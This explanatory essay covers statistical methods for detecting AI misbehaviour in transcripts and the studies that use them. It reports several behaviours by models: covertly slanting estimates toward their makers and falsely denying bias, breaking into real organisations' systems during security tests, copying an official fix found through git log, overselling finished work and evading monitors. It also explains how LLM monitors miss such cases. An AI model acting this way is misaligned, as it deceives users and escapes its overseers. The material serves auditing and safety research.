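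How strong a hunch needs to be depends on what someone does with it. Counting "goblin" in stored responses takes little effort, so even a hunch with an 8% chance of being right may be worth checking. Cancelling a release has larger consequences and requires stronger evidence. OpenAI could have briefly delayed the GPT-4o update and labelled a few hundred replies for flattery, though it presents its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of subjective impressions.

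A reviewer can search for the word "goblin", but has to turn an impression that answers are "slightly off" into something countable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users devised their own checks. Some submitted writing whose quality they already knew, one pretended to be a different person, and others compared answers from successive versions.

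A company could measure how often its testers' hunches are right by having them write down each hunch, and what they expect a count to show, before anyone runs the count. The count should use new responses, because the ones that prompted the hunch will contain the suspicious feature whether or not it is common. The company would also need to keep a record of the hunches that turn out to be wrong.

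## Model preferences that no single answer reveals

A tester who suspects a verbal tic can search for the word, but some biases aren't tied to any particular word. Suppose an investor asks a chatbot how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Both 45% and 50% are reasonable answers, so a reviewer could not object to either. But if the chatbot tends to give the lower figure when the investor is considering the chatbot's maker, its answers favour that company. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Anthropic's Claude models.

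Value leakage occurs when a model's values influence its answers against the user's wishes. A value here is a consistent tendency to favour some kind of outcome, such as one that is morally good or helps a particular company. The leakage is covert if someone who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased.

### One changed detail

Betley and colleagues asked models the same question many times, changed one detail that should not affect the answer, and compared the resulting sets of answers.

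| Task | Request | Detail that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Donation Bet | Estimate a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes | Whether a high or a low estimate sends money to a good cause |
| AI Bubble | Give the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years | The company the user may invest in |
| AGI Tweet | Give the probability that language models will lead to human-level AI by about 2035 | The company tagged in a sceptical tweet |
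| Job Offer | List research papers on how much interesting work matters | The user's employer and the company offering a new job |
| Agentic Grading | Pick the best of four answers, all by the same model | The model names attached to the answers |
| Choosing Activities | Pick one of two leisure activities at random | The two activities |

The researchers asked models what they preferred only in the last task. Each model rated 100 activities from 0 to 100, twenty times each, and then chose one activity from each of 10,000 random pairs in separate conversations. In the other tasks, the researchers inferred the models' values from the slant in their answers. A neutral result there is ambiguous, because a model whose answers do not favour its maker may have no such preference or may keep it out of its answers.

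In the Donation Bet, the threshold was the model's median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet. An unbiased model should therefore help the good cause half the time. If p is the share of estimates that help it, then

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58% of estimates. If slanted estimates always help the good cause and the rest do so half the time, the bias equals the share of estimates that are slanted. About 28% of the GPT-5.6 estimates that help the good cause would then be slanted (0.16/0.58), but a reader couldn't tell from a single estimate whether it was one of them.

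The slants towards a model's own company were smaller. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, when the question named the model's maker instead of another company. A lower number favours the maker in AI Bubble, while a higher number favours it in AGI Tweet.

| Model | AI Bubble | AGI Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
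| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

Claude favoured Anthropic, GPT was neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The AGI Tweet question asks about success by any company, so the named company's prospects do not explain those results. They might explain the AI Bubble results, if a model took that question to be about the named company.

Each model answered about 1,000 times per company and wording, but much smaller samples would have revealed some of these gaps. In one wording of AI Bubble, Claude Opus 4.8 gave figures that were on average 3.4 points lower for Anthropic than for other companies. The published confidence intervals imply that its answers typically varied by about 6 points, so a standard test could detect this gap with about 50 answers for each kind of company. An investor who asks only once has no other answers to compare.

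What an answer includes can also slant it. In 50% of its answers about a job offer from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. When Anthropic was the current employer, it cited the paper in 15%. It also described the paper as a somewhat stronger argument for leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. A user would see a real and relevant paper either way.

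In Choosing Activities, the user asked GPT-5.5 to choose an activity at random, but the correlation between its ratings and how often it chose each activity was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model had access to a clock and to 0.14 when it had a coin-flipping tool. With the clock, the model often read the time first and then decided which digits would mean which activity. It may have been trying to do what was best for the user, since its ratings of what it preferred were highly correlated with its ratings of what would benefit people.

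In the grading task, Anthropic's Claude Code chose mathematical proofs labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Without bias, it would have chosen each label 25% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured its maker's larger model on everyday questions but not on proofs. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both, while a vaguer request to assess the answers fairly removed it only in Claude Code. For anyone who uses models as reviewers, removing the names from the file would be safer still.

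### How seldom the answers admit it

In the Donation Bet, hardly any of the answers shown to users mentioned that the bet might have affected the estimate. In Agentic Grading, each agent did 250 runs on each set of questions, and an LLM judge found that the agents never mentioned bias or using the labels to the user. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of Job Offer answers. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which mentioned it in 54.6% of answers when Anthropic made the offer and 6.1% when Anthropic was the current employer.

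In AI Bubble, Claude models often disclosed a conflict of interest, but no model said in more than 1.7% of its answers that the conflict had skewed its estimate. A general disclosure is of limited use to an investor, who needs to know how far and in which direction to adjust the estimate.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. With a threshold of 40 million giraffe spots, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, which helped the good cause, while repeatedly writing that it was being honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen3.6 often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming to help the good cause, but seldom mentioned this in their final answers.

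Betley and colleagues could calculate a minimum number of false denials, but could not tell which ones were false. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates help the good cause, which implies that 80 are slanted and 10 help it by chance. If 60 of the 90 come with a denial of bias, at most 10 of those denials can be true, so at least 50 are false.

These results are not a ranking of models. The researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude, so they were more likely to keep tasks on which Claude performed badly.

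### Searching for biases automatically

Somebody had to think of each detail that Betley and colleagues varied. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step for yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loans and university applications. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
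2. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might influence a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style.
3. For each feature, a model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. An LLM judge rejects features whose two versions also differ in other ways.
4. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
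5. If it cites the feature as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changes, the procedure drops the feature, because the influence is not hidden.
6. A statistical test checks whether the remaining features push decisions in one direction.

The test in the last step is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If b pairs changed in favour of the feature and c changed against it, the test statistic is

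χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Pairs with the same decision are excluded because they contain no evidence about the direction of a bias. Changes in both directions are expected even without a bias, since a model may decide a borderline case differently each time.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. Over 2,500 pairs of applications, the p-value was about one in a million. These figures imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. A reviewer who read one changed pair would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing the opposite of the overall bias. The model's stated reasons would not have helped much either. In one pair, it rejected one version because of the ratio of debt to income, but approved the other on the grounds that good credit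 outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. In hiring, most of the hidden biases they detected were between 3 and 5 percentage points, and these biases favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. Earlier researchers had found such biases by hand. The procedure also found new ones, including a 4-point preference for Spanish speakers in the model QwQ-32B. In the other tasks, it found biases related to English proficiency and formal writing. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, and some of these features could be legitimate grounds for a decision.

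The search can find only features that the language model proposes after reading 30 applications. The generated versions can also be odd, such as one in which an applicant named Miguel Garcia has a Hindu affiliation. Although every detected bias passed a stricter test, only 67% have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This could be because the intervals ignored the pairing, which would make them wider.

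### The cost of testing 200 candidates

Testing many features produces false findings. If a company tests 200 candidate biases at the 5% level and none is real, it should expect ten to look significant (200 × 0.05) and is almost certain to get at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to 5% or less.

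The correction would change the conclusion about the coding agent that overstated its results in 6% of transcripts with the notice and 3% without it. The p-value of 0.02 is fair evidence if somebody suspected beforehand that the notice had an effect. It is weaker evidence if the notice was the best of 200 candidate conditions, because about four of them would reach that level by chance.

A stricter threshold requires more data. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.66, which multiplies the sample by

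(3.66 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.6

Distinguishing 3% from 6% then takes about 1,930 transcripts per group instead of 750, or 2.6 times as many. With only 750, the company would detect the difference about one time in five instead of four times in five. Even with 2,000 candidates, the multiplier rises only to 3.3.

Paired inputs recover much of this cost. When a model decides on two versions of the same application, differences between applicants cannot hide the effect of the feature. The table shows how much data an 80% chance of detecting the 3.7-point religion effect would require, assuming that the model approves about half of all applications:

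| Design | 5% threshold | 0.00025 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Different applications in each group | 2,900 per group | 7,400 per group |
| Two versions of each application | 800 pairs | 2,100 pairs |

Stored transcripts seldom come in such pairs, so a reviewer usually has to rerun the model to create them.

A company could also save effort by screening all 200 candidates at the 5% level, then using new cases to retest only those that pass. If five of the 200 were real and each test had 80% power, about 14 should pass the screen, four of them real. The second test would need to correct for only 14 comparisons. The two stages would take less than half as many runs as testing all 200 at the strict threshold. However, a real bias would have to pass both tests, and its chance of doing so would be only 64%. Fresh data also gives a fairer estimate of a bias's size, because chance has often exaggerated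 the biases that pass a first test.

Arcuschin and colleagues correct for every feature that enters statistical testing, including those they later drop. The 30 applications used to suggest hypotheses make up only 1–2% of each collection, so they test the hypotheses largely on other applications. To save computation, they check the results in stages, starting with 200 applications and doubling each time. Repeated checks would normally increase the chance of a false finding, so the early thresholds are much stricter. If the final threshold were 0.00025, stopping halfway through would require a p-value of about 0.0000002.

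The correction applies separately to each model on each task. Seven models and three tasks make 21 searches, each with up to a 5% chance of a false finding, so about one search could produce a false finding. Biases that recur across several models are therefore more convincing than those that appear in only one.

### Planted preferences that interviews miss

Paired inputs help only when a tester has some idea of which topics to try. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted preferences that each appeared on a single topic. They instructed one copy of a small Llama model to name the owl as its favourite animal, and trained a second copy to match the first one's word probabilities on unrelated text. They stopped training when the second copy often favoured owls in answers about animals but hardly ever mentioned them elsewhere. They planted a preference for the soft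 drink Fanta in the same way. The training text contained nothing about owls or Fanta, so reading it would not have exposed either preference.

Two automated interviewers, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, then questioned the models in 30 separate sessions each, without knowing the topic, and usually missed the preference. Even a careful reading of the answers gives no evidence about Fanta if the interviewer never brings up drinks.

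More sessions would help, but only partly. If a third of sessions identify Fanta, ten sessions have a 98% chance of including at least one that does. But other sessions may report preferences that do not exist, and a tester who doesn't know the topic cannot tell which report to believe, so Talaei and colleagues measured the share of sessions that succeeded.

Their method makes the preference appear on other topics. They attach a small set of adjustable values to the original model and train only those values to reproduce the suspect model's word probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The attachment is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly copies the most consistent one. According to their theory, many small changes from training mask the preference on unrelated prompts, and the attachment omits most of those changes. The interviewers then question the original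 model with the attachment in place.

| Preference | Interviewer | Sessions that found it in the suspect model | Sessions that found it with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench | 17% | 67% |

With 30 sessions per figure, chance could explain the improvement in the second row (p ≈ 0.2), but not the improvements for Fanta. Larger attachments and full copies also learned to favour Fanta, but Petri found the preference in only 47% of sessions with them.

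The method needs the original model and access to its word probabilities. A developer checking an outside supplier's work would have both, but a member of the public using a chatbot has neither. The method may also be particularly suited to preferences planted this way, because the attachment works much like the instruction that created them. However, Talaei and colleagues report similar amplification in another family of models and after further training.

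### Whether users notice

Users see many answers from the same assistant, so they might notice a slant that a reviewer of single transcripts would miss. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured this in an experiment with 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to use only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Others used the same chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

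Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than those of people whose chatbot did not try to persuade them, in standard deviations:

| Statement | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| It was trying to persuade me | +0.13 | +1.55 |
| It felt biased | +0.12 | +1.28 |

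Covert persuasion made people slightly more suspicious on average, but the difference would be almost impossible to detect in any one person. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a random user of the covertly persuasive chatbot would rate it higher on "trying to persuade me" than a random user of the ordinary chatbot would about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody noticed anything. After the open conversation, the figure would be 86%. The covert effects were only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for several comparisons).

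The slant also made people slightly less willing to keep using the covertly persuasive chatbot or to recommend it, although they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Their opinions moved only 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, compared with 0.36 after the open conversation.

Most participants had too little evidence to notice a slant. They had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot argued its assigned side in 1.2 of them on average. More than half of participants never received such an argument. If only the participants who received one became more suspicious, their ratings for "trying to persuade me" would have risen by about 0.25 standard deviations, which is still small.

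The ratings may overstate or understate what people noticed. The consent form had warned everyone that they might see persuasive information, which ordinary users would not expect. The statements also covered only a general impression, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone realised that the slant concerned basic income or which side it favoured. Chen and Sundar's question about biased training images has a similar limitation.

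As with flattery, people may approve of a slanted assistant. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People who heard arguments for the theory found the chatbot more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against it. These measures don't show whether people noticed that the chatbot was taking a side.

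Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's responses to the same prompts over time. Their own records show that combining evidence across conversations makes it much stronger. Conversations in which the chatbot argued against the participant's view of basic income were about 120 times as common with the secret instructions as without them. Anyone comparing the two groups' transcripts for arguments about basic income would have found the slant easily, but they would first have had to think of checking that topic.

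## Finding six harmful runs among 141,006

Like an auditor looking for a slant, a company looking for dangerous misbehaviour first has to think of the right thing to look for. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, but nobody had noticed any of them until another company's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to look.

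### A search that took a day

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. The six runs formed three incidents:

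| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Reached several hundred rows of one company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Affected 15 outside systems, one of them a security company's | Argued itself back into believing in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered one company's application | Eventually stopped |

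On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to contact had detected the activity.

The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model even wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs (1 − 0.9⁶), and the automated reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

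### What random reading would have found

Six runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500. The chance of finding any of them by reading at random is small until the sample becomes enormous:

| Runs read at random | Chance of at least one harmful run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Practically zero |
| 15,400 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |

At an hour per transcript, the reading in the last row would take one person about 30 years. An hour is optimistic, since each harmful run involved at least 10 hours of work by the model. The table's figures hold only if readers recognise every harmful run they open, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are this rare.

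Four of the six runs came from a single evaluation, so sampling by task would have changed a reviewer's odds of finding one. The size of the change depends on how often Anthropic ran that evaluation, which it has not published. Suppose the 141,006 runs came from 1,000 tasks and a reviewer read one run of each. If Anthropic had run that evaluation only 10 times, the reviewer would have had a 40% chance of picking one of its four harmful runs. With 141 runs, the average per task, the chance would have been 2.8%, and with 1,000 runs it would have been 0.4%. Reading one run per task therefore helps when the company seldom runs the task that produces the harmful runs.

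Knowing which tasks are risky helps more. All the incidents involved evaluations built by the same partner. If that partner's evaluations had made up a tenth of the collection, a random sample of 1,000 of their runs would have had a 36% chance of including a harmful one. Anthropic had no reason to single out the partner beforehand. But after finding one harmful run, a reviewer can read the other runs of the same task and then the partner's other tasks.

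The figure of one in 23,500 covers all the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not the model ever found a connection, so it doesn't measure how readily the models attack real systems. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A reviewer who read ten of those 43 runs at random would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

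### Why most flags are false

When a company knows what it is looking for, it can search every transcript instead of a sample. The search usually has four stages:

1. Somebody writes a definition that is precise enough for different readers to reach the same verdict. "The agent behaved recklessly" is too vague, whereas "the agent reached a system outside the exercise" can be checked against the record.
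2. A cheap filter or an LLM judge applies the definition to every transcript.
3. A stronger model re-examines the transcripts that the first stage flagged.
4. People read those that remain.

The later stages are necessary because even an accurate judge produces mostly false flags when misbehaviour is rare. If π is the share of transcripts with the behaviour, H the judge's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

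πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

This share is called the positive predictive value. With a prevalence of 0.1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%. In 100,000 transcripts, the judge would find 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

Suppose the second judge recognises 95% of the real cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones:

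| Stage | Transcripts examined | Real cases flagged | Innocent transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 100,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Second judge | 5,085 | 86 | 50 | 63% |

People would have to read only 136 transcripts. But each stage misses some real cases, and later stages cannot recover them. The first stage should therefore have a low miss rate, even if this means more false alarms.

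The second judge helps much less if it wrongly flags the same transcripts as the first, and two language models may both flag an innocent transcript that looks suspicious. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 2,500 innocent transcripts would remain and only 3% of the flags would be correct.

When only one run in 23,500 is harmful, false alarms are an even bigger problem. A judge with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 7,050 of the 141,006 runs, or roughly 1,300 for each harmful run it found. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 26,000.

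Test scores can hide this problem. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 examples, half containing misbehaviour and half their harmless counterparts. On such a test, a judge that caught 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses would be right in about 95% of its flags. If only 0.1% of responses contained misbehaviour, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Hit and false-alarm rates can carry over to a new collection if the cases are similar, but the share of correct flags changes with how common misbehaviour is.

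Yang and colleagues also found that judges with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms. Training a small open model on 153,581 examples only partly solved this problem, because the model improved mostly on misbehaviour like that in the training data. A judge that works well on known cases may therefore do badly on new kinds of misbehaviour.

### From 141,006 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic's first search missed an incident. To disclose its findings quickly, the company had an AI agent search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one of these runs, from January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 model had also broken into outside systems. This fourth incident brought the total to seven runs. A better judge would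 not have caught it, because the search never covered those transcripts.

In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

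If those seven runs are the only harmful ones, one in 69 million transcripts was harmful, as was one in 1.3 million of those that reached the second stage. Even a second-stage judge that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 1,000 would leave people with 9,200 harmless ones to read.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The people who designed the search also knew about these incidents, so the search may work less well on others. A stronger test would plant many varied examples in the collection without telling the designers what they looked like.

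### Judges that the transcript persuades

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, an LLM judge, reads transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, so it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the judge to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the judge only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

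If the reasoning were always hidden, the judge could miss harmful runs. It flagged the internal research model's run only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The actions and results alone looked much like an ordinary exercise. A company could have its judge read each transcript with and without the reasoning and keep any that it flags in either version, although this would add false alarms.

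Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which block misuse of its public models, would have stopped all three incidents. But they reacted to the instructions alone, because any capture-the-flag exercise asks for an attack. They would presumably flag harmless runs of the same exercises too, and flags on nearly every run would not help reviewers find the six harmful ones. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

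In a separate effort to find flawed training tasks, Anthropic discovered that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left the flawed tasks in use for longer. Reviewers can easily make this mistake once they have learned that most flags are false. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

Even after a search finds the right transcript, people may misinterpret it. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

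### Actions outside the definition

A search can find only the cases that fit its definition. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorted them into four categories, which included running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form and getting around a restriction on data. It considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their effects minimal.

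In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

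The model in this case was supposed to be using the web, so internet access was no sign of trouble, and submitting a form does not resemble breaking into a system. A definition that covers both incidents would have to be something like "the agent affected a real person or organisation in a way that nobody authorised". That is harder for a judge to apply, because a transcript often does not show what somebody authorised or whether a website is real. Looking for misbehaviour without any definition requires different tools.

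### Severe cases in 8,600 coding sessions

Anthropic wanted to find every case, whereas other researchers have used LLM judges to estimate how common a behaviour is. A 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Overselling means making the agent's work sound more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, much like the overstatement in the invented example. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without permission.

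An LLM judge received detailed instructions for identifying each behaviour. For overselling, it had to list the agent's claims, look for the evidence behind each one and decide whether the claims would mislead a reasonable user. A case counted as severe if the consequences were serious or the misconduct was blatant.

The researchers then checked the judge in three ways:

- They ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases that it had called severe and rewrote the instructions.
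- They compared its verdicts with a small set of sessions that people had labelled by hand.
- They had a second model, from a different company, make the best case for the agent's innocence in every severe case and decide whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed disagreements and revised the instructions again.

Most of this effort went into removing false alarms rather than finding missed cases. A random sample of 100 sessions should contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour, far too few to estimate how many the judge overlooks. The judge also had to treat unclear cases as not severe. Both choices make the reported cases more trustworthy but may understate the rates. The researchers say that lies by omission were especially hard to catch because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing.

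The rate of monitor evasion also depends on whose sessions are in the collection. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user had given the agent explicit rules about code review, so the rate for a typical user could be lower than 1.9%. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

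### How a judge's errors change the rate

The share of transcripts that a judge flags is not the share that contain the behaviour. If π is the true rate, the judge will flag

q = πH + (1 − π)F

and solving this for π gives a corrected estimate:

π = (q − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of transcripts. Depending on its accuracy, this could mean very different things:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True rate of the behaviour |
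|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 0% |

Small differences in the judge's false-alarm rate matter most when the behaviour is rare, because nearly all transcripts are then innocent. These differences are also hard to measure. If people confirm that 300 transcripts are innocent and the judge flags none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the judge catches 90% of the real cases, the true rate of the behaviour could then be anywhere from 1.0% to 2.1%.

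Having people check the flags is often more efficient. If a judge flags 1.9% of 8,600 transcripts, a small team could read all of the roughly 163 flagged transcripts in full. This removes the false alarms and leaves only the misses to estimate. If the team also read 300 random transcripts that the judge had passed and found no cases, up to about 1% of the remaining 8,437, or 84 transcripts, could still be misses. If all 163 flags were real, the true rate would be between 1.9% and 2.9%.

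If the judge's error rate differs between groups, the groups can appear to behave differently when they don't. Suppose the coding agent behaves the same with and without the notice that nobody will check its work, but the notice makes the judge more likely to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of innocent transcripts with the notice and 1% of those without it, the notice will appear to raise the rate of misbehaviour by about two percentage points. Removing the notice before the judge reads the transcript would prevent this, as long as the agent's own messages don't mention it.

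### Tools for building a judge

Several organisations now offer software for this work. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a step-by-step procedure for an LLM judge. Users can label transcripts together, use their labels to improve the judge and then measure how common the behaviour is.

Inspect Scout is a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a joint paper that uses Inspect Scout in case studies. CAISI had already used AI tools to find agents cheating on its own evaluations. In the process the joint paper describes, researchers prepare the transcripts, design a scanner (an automatic check for one feature), then repeatedly test and revise it.

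A judge needs more testing when the feature it looks for is rare. The AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts and found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts and that about 30% of the messages from several agents amounted to giving up. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would barely affect these figures, but it would be useless for estimating a rate of one in 1,000.

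Neither tool makes a judge accurate by itself, so users have to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels for each new behaviour. They also need to keep some labels aside for the final test, because a judge revised until it agrees with 100 labelled transcripts will look more accurate on those 100 than on new ones. For rare behaviour, a random sample of transcripts will contain hardly any real cases, so users have to add known or planted ones to measure the hit rate, and measure the false-alarm rate separately on ordinary transcripts.

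## Searching transcripts without knowing what to look for

An LLM judge can search every transcript for a defined behaviour, as in Anthropic's search for unauthorised access, but it may overlook misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on repairing known faults in real software. A flawed version of the test included each project's later history, so an agent could run `git log`, find the official repair and copy it. The researchers showed one such `git log` action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, it flagged the action.

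This is a single case, and the description more or less gave the judge the answer. Programmers use git log all the time, so the first verdict was reasonable for anyone who didn't know how the test worked. But a judge can't discover an exploit if it needs someone to describe the exploit first.

Two methods published in 2026 start without a description of the misbehaviour to look for. Hodoscope, a free tool from Carnegie Mellon University, compares groups of agent runs and shows a person what is distinctive about each group. OpenAI's method starts from conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.

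### How Hodoscope compares groups

The groups can be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. The procedure works as follows:

1. Software splits every run into single actions, such as reading a file or running a command.
2. A language model describes each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out the names of files and projects. Two agents that search for a function in different projects should get nearly the same description.
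3. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 3,072 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A program called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
5. The software estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
6. A person looks at the areas where a group stands out, clicks on points to read the original actions, and decides whether they are misbehaviour.

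With K groups, the density difference for group g at a point p on the map is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

where f_g is the density of group g and the sum runs over every other group h. To estimate a density, the software puts a small smooth hill on each of the group's points and averages the hills. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group does not stand out merely because it has more actions. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue.

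In an invented example, three models attempt the same programming tasks. For simplicity, the map has four areas of equal size, so the share of a model's actions in an area can stand in for the density there:

| Area of the map | Model A | Model B | Model C | A minus the average of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 40% | 42% | 44% | −3 |
| Editing code | 30% | 31% | 29% | 0 |
| Running tests | 22% | 26% | 26% | −4 |
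| Reading the project's history | 8% | 1% | 1% | +7 |

Reading the project's history is model A's least common activity, but it is the one that stands out, so a reviewer would click on a few of the points for it first. On a real map, a rare behaviour stands out only if its descriptions are similar enough to form a tight cluster, because the method subtracts densities rather than dividing them.

Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. The list starts with the action in the group's most distinctive area and then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

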